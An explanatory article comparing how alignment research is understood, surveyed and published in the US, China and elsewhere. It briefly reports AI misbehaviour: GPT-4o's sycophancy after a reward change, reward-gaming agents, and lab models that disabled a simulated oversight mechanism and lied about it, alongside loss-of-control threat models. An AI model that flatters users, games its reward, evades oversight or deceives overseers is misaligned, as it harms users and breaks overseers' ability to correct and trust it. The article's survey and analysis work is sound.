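# How AI Alignment Research Is Valued and Understood in Different Countries

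## What does alignment mean, and what counts as valuing it?

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend, and the term also refers to research on that problem. As early as 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. According to Jha, Svarc and Bagiński's *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), the phrase "AI alignment" appeared only around 2016, among researchers thinking about systems far more capable than any that existed then, and other academics and companies adopted it over the next few years.

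Governments came to the subject later. In November 2023, governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific assessment of the risks. The second edition of the resulting *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. So there is wide agreement that the subject deserves attention, but much less on how much it deserves or what exactly it is. Researchers, companies and governments in the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere use the word "alignment" for rather different projects, and some praise the research without funding it.

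### A chatbot that learned to flatter

An episode at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, shows how a system can score well in training and still not do what its makers wanted. To turn a raw language model into a chatbot, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer receives several numerical scores called reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT‑4o in April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

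Such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The updated model flattered its users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and began a full rollback four days after the rollout started. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI tentatively concluded that together they had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

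Bengio and colleagues use the term goal misspecification for cases where the training objective is an imperfect stand-in for the goal people had in mind. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from accurate rewards. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

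### Three senses of the word

The word "alignment" covers at least three aims, and it matters a lot which one a speaker means. Calling GPT‑4o misaligned judges it by OpenAI's wishes rather than those of the users who pressed thumbs-up. One could also judge it by the users' wishes, or by society's. OpenAI partly acknowledges this difficulty in its first post on the case, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it says that 500 million people across every culture use ChatGPT each week and that no single default can capture every preference.

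The most modest aim is to get a system to follow instructions. Even this is difficult, because nobody wants instructions followed completely literally. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent that engineers trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. He therefore distinguishes between what a person instructs, intends, prefers, would prefer if better informed, and would actually benefit from. Much commercial work focuses on instructions and intentions. Jha and colleagues call the corresponding ideal "task reliability". On this view, a model that invents facts is to that extent misaligned, because it does its job badly.

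A more ambitious aim is to make a system conform to a society's values. The last item on Gabriel's list is an agent that does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". This leaves open which society is meant and who speaks for it. Gabriel thinks data about how people behave can't settle the matter, since people can be mistaken about what is right. He also doubts what he calls the simple thesis, that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they like afterwards. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, which suits moral theories that tell us to maximise something, such as total happiness. It suits theories based on rights less well, because rights limit what one may do to increase such a total. If Gabriel is correct, the methods engineers choose could make some countries' moral and political ideas easier to build in than others'.

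A government can also describe making chatbots respect official opinion as alignment. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an argument by Ball and Hackemann that alignment methods can also serve censorship and manipulation. The technique that stops a model from insulting people can also be used to stop it from discussing a banned subject. Jha and colleagues describe a related ideal, "social judiciousness", under which a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable social trends. This only roughly matches the aim of conforming to a society's values, since a model could conform closely and still make that society's prejudices worse.

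Alignment also means keeping highly capable systems under human control, which was the term's original meaning. The fear is that a future system will pursue an objective people did not intend, hide this, and act on it once nobody can interfere. The danger comes from the system's competence. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, treat human control and human values as parts of one challenge, whereas *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats them as separate problems, so people could solve one and fail at the other. Of the possible failures, it ranks a misaligned superintelligence that nobody controls as the worst, followed by a misaligned one under human control, then an aligned one beyond control. The order of the last two is open to dispute. A controlled system can be corrected if its values turn out to be wrong, so people who distrust its builders' values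 have good reason to prefer a system that can be controlled.

These aims can conflict. For example, work that reduces a model's tendency to make things up improves task reliability, and someone worried about misinformation will welcome it too. But Jha and colleagues point out that a researcher worried about takeover may object to this work, unless it comes with specific countermeasures, because it makes the system more competent. Two people can therefore both say they value alignment while each regards the other's research as harmful.

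### Where alignment sits within AI safety

AI safety is the wider effort to prevent harm from AI. It includes alignment, testing, preventing misuse, and security, which means protecting the system from attack and its code from theft. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. A system can be aligned with its user and still be unsafe, as when a chatbot helps a criminal write malicious software. Frontier AI safety deals specifically with the most capable general-purpose models and the severe harms they might cause.

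*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment should not count as a part of safety at all. It draws on a distinction made by engineers who certify aircraft or power stations, between a system that does what it is for and a system that does not hurt anyone. On this view, alignment is a requirement like any other, and developers who equate meeting their own intentions with safety avoid the harder job of preventing harm. The objection is stronger against the modest aim of following instructions than against the aim of human control, where failure to meet the requirement is itself the hazard. Officials sometimes use "safety" more broadly. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw ties it closely to inclusion and to the readiness of institutions.

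Three more terms come up often in the national debates. **Loss of control** means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, and they name three conditions: the system has the necessary capabilities, it has a propensity to use them against human control, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Laboratory experiments have produced crude versions of this behaviour, in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Experts disagree about whether anything like this could happen on a large scale because they disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

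**Existential risk** is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control is one way this could happen, but someone can take loss of control seriously, for example as a threat to a power grid, without believing that extinction is likely.

An **open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT‑4o in about a day because the model ran on machines the company controlled. If OpenAI had published the weights, it could have released a better version but could not have recalled the copies people had downloaded. People concerned with control see this as a serious objection to open release, while people who distrust the few companies that hold the strongest models see openness as a safeguard.

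### Five ways of measuring how far a community values the research

The easiest way to find out whether researchers value alignment is to ask them, but agreeing that it matters takes no effort and may rest on little knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. More than three quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while a third had at most heard of the alignment problem. Only about a tenth of the people Field wrote to replied, and those who did may well be the ones who care about the subject.

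Publications show what people work on, but the count depends on which papers are included. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They filtered these with 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442. Of those, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. The total could therefore be 2,874 or 6,442, depending on whether work on fairness and accountability is included, and a country strong in fairness research will rank higher if it is. Their count also leaves out preprints and research that a company posts only on its own website.

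Hiring and funding are harder to fake than other signs that an institution values alignment. A university that hires six people to study alignment hires six fewer people in other fields. But these measures also depend on how employers label the work. One firm may count an engineer who trains its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests as an alignment researcher, while another may count the same engineer as product staff.

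Company practice means what developers do before and after they release a model: which tests they run, whether a bad result can stop a launch, and what they publish. Many publish a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how each company will manage risk as its models improve. A company may not keep to its framework, however, and its research may not reach its products. OpenAI had staff studying problems close to sycophancy before the GPT‑4o update, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

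Public policy ranges from speeches to research grants to binding law. Some governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. According to Bengio and colleagues, most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of it legally required.

An invented example shows how far these measures can come apart. Suppose that Arden has 2,000 AI researchers and Brey has 40,000.

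| Measure | Arden | Brey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who call alignment important | 80% | 45% |
| Alignment papers a year | 40 | 400 |
| Full-time alignment jobs | 15 | 300 |
| Practice of the largest company | Releases open-weight models with no published safety tests | Publishes a system card with every model |
| Public policy | Law requires tests for loss of control | No law |

Arden ranks first on opinion and policy, and Brey ranks first on papers, jobs and company practice. Arden also leads when papers are counted relative to the number of researchers, with two for every hundred researchers against Brey's one. There is no single answer to which country values alignment more, and averaging the five rows would hide the conflict between Arden's law and its largest company.

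### Why a country is a rough unit

Papers, people and firms often have only loose ties to a country, although the example also assumed that they belong to one. A researcher may grow up in one country, take a doctorate in a second and work in a third, and a publication count will usually credit the country where she works. Someone studying how a national culture regards alignment might instead credit the country where she learned to think about it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* has three authors, two of whom list institutes in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and it was published at a conference in Seoul.

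Companies are also hard to assign to one country. Gabriel wrote his paper on values at DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by the American company Alphabet. DeepMind's alignment work could count as British because the staff are in London, or as American because the owner is American. If Alphabet changed its release policy in California, one of Britain's best-known laboratories might change its practice without any shift in British opinion.

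People within a single country also disagree, partly because of their occupations. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations in their network joined authors from the same side of the divide between safety and ethics. The safety side mostly treats alignment as a problem of control and the ethics side as one of justice, and each has its own institutions and reading lists. When Field asked respondents to rate, on a scale of one to five, whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. The safety researchers made up less than a tenth of the sample, and most of them came through one fellowship in Cambridge, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But a gap of that size could distort comparisons between countries. A survey that reached mostly safety researchers in one country and mostly engineers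 in another would find a large difference between the two countries even if there were none.

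## What do AI researchers in different countries say about safety?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys want more work on AI safety. There is little sign that those who studied in China or elsewhere in Asia care about it less than those who studied in the United States, and on a few questions they seem more worried. But the evidence is limited because the surveys mostly reach people who publish in English, few break down any answers by region, and those that do usually group researchers by where they took their first degree rather than where they work now.

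### American and Chinese graduates in 2019

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) is the oldest and most direct comparison of the two countries. It reports a survey from September and October 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. The survey was sent to 3,030 researchers with papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 524 (17%) answered at least part of it, and about 284 answered the questions on safety.

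Zhang and colleagues described safety research to respondents as work that makes AI systems harder to break, easier to trust and more likely to do what their operators intend. This is close to the most modest sense of alignment, and someone could support such research without having thought about loss of control. Given this definition, 68% wanted safety research to have a higher priority than it did then, and only 5% wanted a lower one.

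Respondents also rated their own familiarity with safety research from 0 (never heard of it) to 4 (have worked on it). Those who took their first degree in the United States averaged 2.48, and those who took it in China averaged 1.98. The groups were small (56 and 42 people), so the half-point gap has a margin of error of about 0.44 either way. European graduates averaged 2.12, much closer to the Chinese figure than to the American one.

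Zhang and colleagues asked researchers whether AI safety should get more priority, but published the American and Chinese averages only as a chart, without the numbers. They did estimate how answers varied with where researchers earned their degrees, comparing people similar in gender, place of work, type of job and familiarity with the subject. On a scale from −2 to 2, American graduates scored 0.09 points higher than Asian graduates, with a margin of about 0.4, so there was no detectable difference. However, "Asia" here combines China with India, Japan, South Korea and others.

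Respondents also rated, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage particular problems carefully over the next ten years. The table gives some of the average ratings, with the number of people who answered in brackets.

| Question | First degree in the US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI safety research (0–4) | 2.48 (56) | 1.98 (42) |
| Making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" (0–3) | 2.19 (31) | 2.53 (23) |
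| Preventing critical failures, such as a power cut lasting days (0–3) | 2.57 (43) | 2.58 (22) |
| Preventing surveillance that violates privacy and liberty (0–3) | 2.50 (30) | 2.10 (27) |
| Reducing risks from US–China competition over AI (0–3) | 1.90 (39) | 2.26 (17) |
| How openly researchers should share trained models (0–5) | 3.25 (30) | 3.67 (18) |

Chinese graduates knew less about safety research than American graduates but rated alignment as more important. It ranked fifth of thirteen issues among the Chinese graduates and eleventh among the Americans. The 0.34 gap between their ratings is about as large as its margin of error because the groups were small. The evidence for a difference is a little stronger for Asian graduates as a whole, who gave alignment an average rating of 2.51, compared with 2.18 for North Americans. Chinese and American graduates gave almost the same answer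 on critical failures, the item closest to a large accident.

The last row matters for the debate about open-weight models. A score of 3 means researchers should feel encouraged to share, and 4 means they need a very strong reason not to. Asian graduates averaged 4.04 for trained models and North American graduates 3.16, one of the clearest regional differences in the survey. The Chinese figure lies between the two, so other Asian countries must account for much of the gap. Both groups were thinking of the models of 2019, which could do far less harm than today's.

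### More fear of extinction, and more hope

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has put similar questions to AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which went to people who had published at six leading venues in 2022. The group offered each participant $50 and received 2,778 responses over two weeks in October 2023, a response rate of 15%.

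In a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority. The survey's definition of this research was broader than the one from 2019 and gave work on long-term existential risks as an example. Respondents also read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who responded, 54% called this alignment problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. The paper does not break down any of these answers by region.

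Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 10% among those who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe.

Another question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point, and then divide 100% between five possible effects on humanity in the long run. These were the medians:

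| Long-run outcome | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad (such as human extinction) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The Asian graduates therefore look more worried than the others on one question and more hopeful on the other. The two answers don't contradict each other. Suppose one researcher gives a 60% chance to good outcomes, 20% to neutral ones, 10% to moderately bad ones and 10% to extinction, while a colleague gives the same outcomes 45%, 25%, 25% and 5%. The first researcher gives higher chances to both good outcomes and extinction because she thinks neutral and moderately bad outcomes are less likely.

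This example doesn't fully explain the survey results. It gives the two researchers different chances of the worst outcome, but in the survey the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every region. It doesn't explain why Asian graduates gave 10% when asked only about extinction and disempowerment, but 5% when they had to divide probability among five outcomes.

Part of the reason may be that the questions cover different things. Someone who expects machines to take over the world and run it kindly expects permanent disempowerment, but might not call it extremely bad. Having to divide up 100% also reminds people of other possible outcomes. A similar gap appears in the sample as a whole, so the pattern is not peculiar to Asia. Among all respondents, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but between 41% and 51% gave at least that chance to extinction or disempowerment when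 asked about it directly.

Medians can also exaggerate a difference. People who estimate small probabilities tend to choose round numbers. If 51 of 100 people answer 5% and the other 49 answer 10%, the median is 5%. If two people then switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%. Grace and colleagues give neither the number of people in each region who answered the extinction question nor the spread of their answers, so readers can't tell whether the regional gap reflects a large or small difference of opinion. The five medians in each column of the table don't add up to 100% because each is calculated separately, and together they may not match any one person's answers.

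The wording made as much difference as the region did. Grace and colleagues gave three versions of the extinction question to different people. The median answer was 5% for the version about "future AI advances" and 10% for the version specifically about humans being unable to control advanced AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. If naming a cause can double the median, then a doubling between regions is weak evidence of a deep difference in outlook.

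Beliefs about timing might also contribute. People with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than everyone else. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist when they answered the question about five outcomes, but not when they answered the one about extinction alone, so people who are more confident that the machines will arrive have reason to give a higher figure on the extinction question. If two researchers agree that the machines would carry a 10% risk of extinction, one who is 90% sure they will arrive should answer 9%, and one who is 50% sure should answer 5%. This explains why Asian graduates would give a higher figure than Americans on the extinction question, but not why they gave a higher figure there than on the question about five outcomes.

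The survey is only modest evidence that researchers educated in Asia fear extinction more than others do, but it is stronger evidence that they do not dismiss the idea.

### What researchers mention unprompted

Researchers gave very different answers to an open question. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 researchers who had written AI preprints to take an unpaid survey in English. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of 7.6% and analyses 4,260 responses. The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories by hand.

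Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, and 4.0% were about alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues use the figure for existential risk to counter the AI safety field's concern with long-term and speculative dangers.

The question doesn't support that conclusion. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry more about losing her job, which seems nearer and more likely. For comparison, when AI Impacts asked researchers in October 2023 to rate a list of scenarios, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Nine months later, fewer than one in ten named it as their greatest worry in the London survey, probably because the question was different rather than because researchers had stopped caring. Asking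 for a single worry shows what is foremost in people's minds, but not how seriously they take other risks when asked about them.

The figure also depends on how finely the researchers divided the answers. Besides existential risk and alignment, they had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). The five categories add up to 12%, but some answers fell into more than one, so the true share is between 4% and 12%. At the top of that range, worries of this sort would be more common than worry about malicious use, but less common than worry about misuse of all kinds, which appeared in nearly a quarter of the answers.

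O'Donovan and colleagues reasonably object that surveys asking for probabilities treat researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hide how uncertain they are. Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the experimenters put the question. It is reasonable to take the probabilities as a rough sign of how seriously researchers regard the danger, but unwise to treat them as measurements of it.

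The London survey paper does not break down researchers' worries by country, a missed opportunity for comparison. Of the 3,765 respondents who gave their country of work, 25% worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China. The respondents in China numbered about 300, several times the number of Chinese graduates who answered the safety questions in 2019. The paper does compare researchers in Britain with the rest, and reports no substantial divergence on any major issue.

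Respondents' main worries varied with their expectations of AI. Among all respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. The questionnaire did not define the term, but it usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. So the share of researchers who worry about alignment could differ between two countries simply because their researchers have different expectations of how far AI will advance.

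### Interviews about AI that builds AI

Interviews can show why people hold their views, but they are weak evidence of how common those views are. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI develops better AI, which develops still better AI, until it no longer needs human help. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

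Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found through papers on the subject and others at relevant workshops. Ten participants came through personal networks, including contacts from a training programme in alignment research. People who had already thought about intelligence explosions were therefore much more likely to take part than people who hadn't, so the participants were not a cross-section of the profession.

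Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for their own use, out of public view. Several worried that this would leave outsiders with less information. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. The researchers disagreed about "red lines", limits that should bring a strong response from developers or governments if crossed.

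The study does not identify the participants' countries, and its design leaves out China almost entirely. It defines frontier companies as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so nobody at a Chinese company could count as a frontier researcher. The interviews therefore do not show whether people at DeepSeek or Alibaba share the worries of those 20 researchers.

### Researchers are not the public

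Surveys of the general public are a poor substitute for surveys of researchers, even within one country. Zhang and colleagues compared their respondents with 2,000 American adults who had answered similar questions in 2018. The American public rated the importance of safe and aligned AI at 2.55 out of 3, while the researchers rated it at 2.35. The public's rating was nearly the same as that of the Chinese graduates (2.53) and well above that of the American graduates (2.19). The American public was also much more concerned about the risks of competition with China (2.52) than the researchers were (1.77).

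In Britain, the public is more pessimistic than researchers about AI overall. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 survey of the public by the Office for National Statistics. They found that 28% of the public but only 9% of researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and that 36% of the public but fewer than 1% of researchers did not believe AI could have a positive effect on people's lives. Yet both groups picked the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime.

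The researchers in that comparison came from all over the world, but those in Britain gave broadly similar answers to the rest. The gap between researchers and the British public therefore probably has more to do with occupation than with nationality. Comparing the British public with researchers in China would show a large difference that could easily be mistaken for an effect of national culture.

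### Where people studied and where they work

The regional figures from 2019 and 2023 group people by where they took their first degree. In the 2019 survey, 39% of respondents had taken theirs in Asia, but only 12% worked there, so at least two-thirds of those who studied in Asia had moved away, mostly to North America or Europe. On average, respondents had finished their first degree ten years earlier.

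Very few of the respondents counted as Chinese did their research in China. Zhang and colleagues asked about the American and Chinese militaries only if a respondent worked in one of those two countries, and just 10 of the 126 answers came from China. The survey's "Chinese" averages therefore largely describe people who had left. They may differ from those who stayed, and they have also spent years among foreign colleagues.

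Zhang and colleagues also ran regressions, which estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant, to separate the effect of where people studied from that of where they worked. People working in the United States rated the thirteen problems as less important than people working in China did, by an average of 0.20 points out of 3. Whether they had taken their first degree in America or China made hardly any difference (0.03 points). The effect of workplace is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and it is based on only a handful of people in China. But it suggests that surveys that group researchers by where they took their degree could miss a real difference between the two countries.

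Trust showed the opposite pattern. Respondents rated how far they trusted various bodies to develop and use AI in the public interest, again from 0 to 3. Working in America rather than China made no difference, but American graduates gave ratings 0.36 points lower than Chinese graduates. The gap was widest for Chinese institutions. American graduates gave the Chinese government 0.14, while Chinese graduates gave it 1.30. Chinese graduates rated the American government only slightly lower, at 1.00. Some people with family or careers in China may also have hesitated to criticise its government in a survey run from foreign universities. The two groups were much closer on an intergovernmental research body like CERN, the European physics laboratory (2.13 from American graduates and 2.09 from Chinese graduates).

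### Language and who answers

The London survey was available only in English and recruited researchers who had published in English, so it left out those who publish only in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. They may well read different things about AI and worry about different dangers. Even researchers who read English easily may interpret the questions differently. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a Chinese researcher who says that AI safety deserves priority might be thinking of cyberattacks. Defining the term at the start of the question helps, as the 2019 and 2023 surveys did, but an open question doesn't include a definition.

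Self-selection is another difficulty, as between 83% and 92% of the people contacted for these surveys did not reply. If the people most interested in AI's dangers are also the most likely to answer, every country's figures will be too high. This bias may also be stronger in some countries than in others, which would distort comparisons between them. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of people who had and had not responded, and found that those in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average. The $50 reward also varied, since participants in some countries could only direct the money to charity.

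Comparing surveys from different years is even riskier. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions of the AI Impacts survey, the year by which researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047. Surveying one country in 2022 and another in 2023 could therefore have shown a 13-year gap even if researchers in the two countries agreed.

People who work in companies are most often missing from these surveys. In 2023, industry researchers were 61% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and more than three quarters of the respondents in the London survey worked in universities or research organisations. The attitude of people in companies to safety may matter most, because companies build the most capable systems in both America and China.

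## How much safety research does each country publish?

American institutions publish the most papers on AI safety, followed by Chinese institutions. The gap is wider when measured as a share of each country's AI research. About one American AI paper in 22 is about safety, compared with one Chinese paper in 68. But Chinese output of safety papers has grown much faster, and may have come close to the American level by 2024. These figures depend on a very broad definition of safety, in which alignment is only one of about ten topics.

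### America, China and the rest

The widest comparison comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO's *AI safety* has figures for papers from 2019 to 2024, and ETO has matching figures for AI research as a whole. In the table, "most-cited" safety papers are the top 10% by citations among safety papers from the same year. The fifth column is each country's number of safety papers divided by its number of AI papers.

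| Country | Safety papers | Share of world's safety papers | Share of world's AI papers | Safety as share of country's AI papers | Share of most-cited safety papers | Citations per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 14% | 4.5% | 30% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 25% | 1.5% | 16% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 4% | 3.9% | 5% | 32.3 |
| Britain | 2,471 | 4% | 4% | 3.2% | 6% | 37.8 |
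| India | 2,327 | 4% | 10% | 1.2% | 2% | 13.0 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 2% | 3.4% | 4% | 39.8 |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 2% | 2.9% | under 2% | 32.0 |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 3% | 1.6% | under 2% | 26.9 |

China's 1.5% might be low because so many Chinese papers apply AI to routine engineering, where safety in this sense rarely comes up. State Grid, the Chinese electricity company, published 1,834 AI papers. Excluding such papers would close the gap only if they made up at least two-thirds of all Chinese AI papers, or an even larger share if similar American papers were also excluded.

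Language doesn't obviously explain the gap either. ETO counts only papers with English titles and abstracts, but this lowers China's totals for both safety and AI overall. It would lower the percentage only if Chinese researchers were more likely to write in Chinese about safety than about other AI topics. India and Japan also have low percentages, so the cause may not be specific to China.

ETO does not publish each country's share of all citations, but multiplying papers by citations per paper gives about 569,000 citations for the United States and 240,000 for China. That is a ratio of 2.4 to 1, compared with 1.7 to 1 for papers. But Chinese safety papers are newer on average, so they have had less time to collect citations. The most-cited list avoids this problem by comparing papers from the same year. About 13.5% of Chinese safety papers make the list, almost the same as the American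 13.9%, while about 4% of Indian papers do.

The six-year totals also don't show how quickly China has been catching up. Between 2019 and 2024, its annual output of safety papers grew by 365%, while America's grew by 66%. If output grew at a steady rate in each country, the totals imply roughly 2,500 American papers and 2,100 Chinese ones in 2024, though growth was probably uneven.

### How the counters decide what is safety research

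ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes safety research as work on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in the real world. CSET staff read a sample of papers and marked which ones fit this description. The team then wrote simple rules for finding such papers, some based on keywords, and kept the rules that were right about at least 74% of the papers they picked out. They used these rules to roughly label more papers, trained a classifier on the labels, and ran it on every English-language AI paper in ETO's database. A paper counts once for each country where an author's institution is based, so a joint paper from Beijing and Boston counts for both China and the United States.

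The definition includes robustness (whether a system works reliably on unfamiliar or hostile inputs), explainability, bias and alignment. It leaves out most research on privacy, although someone could reasonably regard a model that leaks medical records as unsafe. ETO's *AI + information privacy* counts that research separately, and adding it to the safety papers changes how the countries rank.

| Country | Safety papers | Privacy papers | Sum | Rank before | Rank after |
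|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 1,255 | 13,084 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 6,772 | 1,781 | 8,553 | 2 | 2 |
| India | 2,327 | 1,204 | 3,531 | 5 | 3 |
| Britain | 2,471 | 314 | 2,785 | 4 | 4 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 186 | 2,774 | 3 | 5 |

Some papers may appear in both the safety and privacy counts, which would make the sums too high. India would still come third even if three-fifths of its privacy papers were also in the safety count, but the difference between Britain and Germany is so small that a correction of that size could erase it.

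China, rather than the United States, ranks first in research on whether AI systems can withstand attack. It accounts for 27% of papers in ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* category, which covers attacks on AI systems and defences against them, compared with 18% for the United States. China's 8,984 papers in this category exceed its entire safety total, so at least 2,212 of them must fall outside ETO's count of safety research, even though robustness is on ETO's list of safety topics.

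Content moderation is harder to classify. ETO's definition excludes the use of AI to solve problems that exist independently of it, such as crime. It presumably excludes software that finds banned posts on a social network but includes methods that stop a chatbot from writing such posts.

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, also from CSET, uses a method that depends less on the wording of individual papers. It starts with clusters of papers linked by citations and identifies those with many papers on robustness, interpretability or reward learning. This can pick up relevant work that uses unusual vocabulary, but it can also bring in irrelevant papers from the same cluster.

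Counts published in different years aren't always comparable, even when they come from the same organisation. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that 30% of about 45,000 safety papers from 2018 to 2023 had American authors, or roughly 13,500 papers. The current edition replaces 2018 with 2024, when Americans almost certainly published more, yet its American total is only 11,829, so the fall must come mainly from changes in the data or the method. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate information about where authors work, which may be part of the reason. The American share of the most-cited papers fell even more steeply, from 58% in *The state of global AI safety research* to 44% and then 30% in the next two editions, but this is not good evidence that American research collapsed.

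### A narrower count for China

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, uses a much stricter rule. It includes papers and preprints with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors", but only if they study frontier models, by which it means mainly large general-purpose models, along with AI models for scientific research. It leaves out safety research on smaller models and topics such as data security, which the word *anquan* would also cover.

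By this rule, Chinese researchers produced an average of nearly 15 papers a month in the six months to spring 2024, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months. Alignment was the most common topic. ETO's Chinese total averages 94 papers a month over six years, so the field looks at least six times larger under ETO's definition.

The rise from 6 to 15 is hard to interpret. The count includes researchers at Tsinghua University and the company RealAI who tested the chatbot Bard and the model GPT-4V against manipulated images, but it would have excluded a team that tested how well a small image classifier resisted attack. The count can therefore rise when robustness researchers switch to larger models. Many researchers were switching at the time. ETO reports that research on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024. Interest in safety may well have grown too, but the count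 doesn't show how much of the rise is due to it.

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition in July 2026. Monthly output reportedly rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, but this figure is unconfirmed. It can't be safely combined with the 2024 figure of 15 papers a month without checking that the rule for including papers stayed the same. In 2024 Concordia AI counted GPT-3.5 as a frontier model but not GPT-3. Under that threshold, almost any paper on a current language model would now qualify, while a higher threshold would exclude some kinds of work that used to count.

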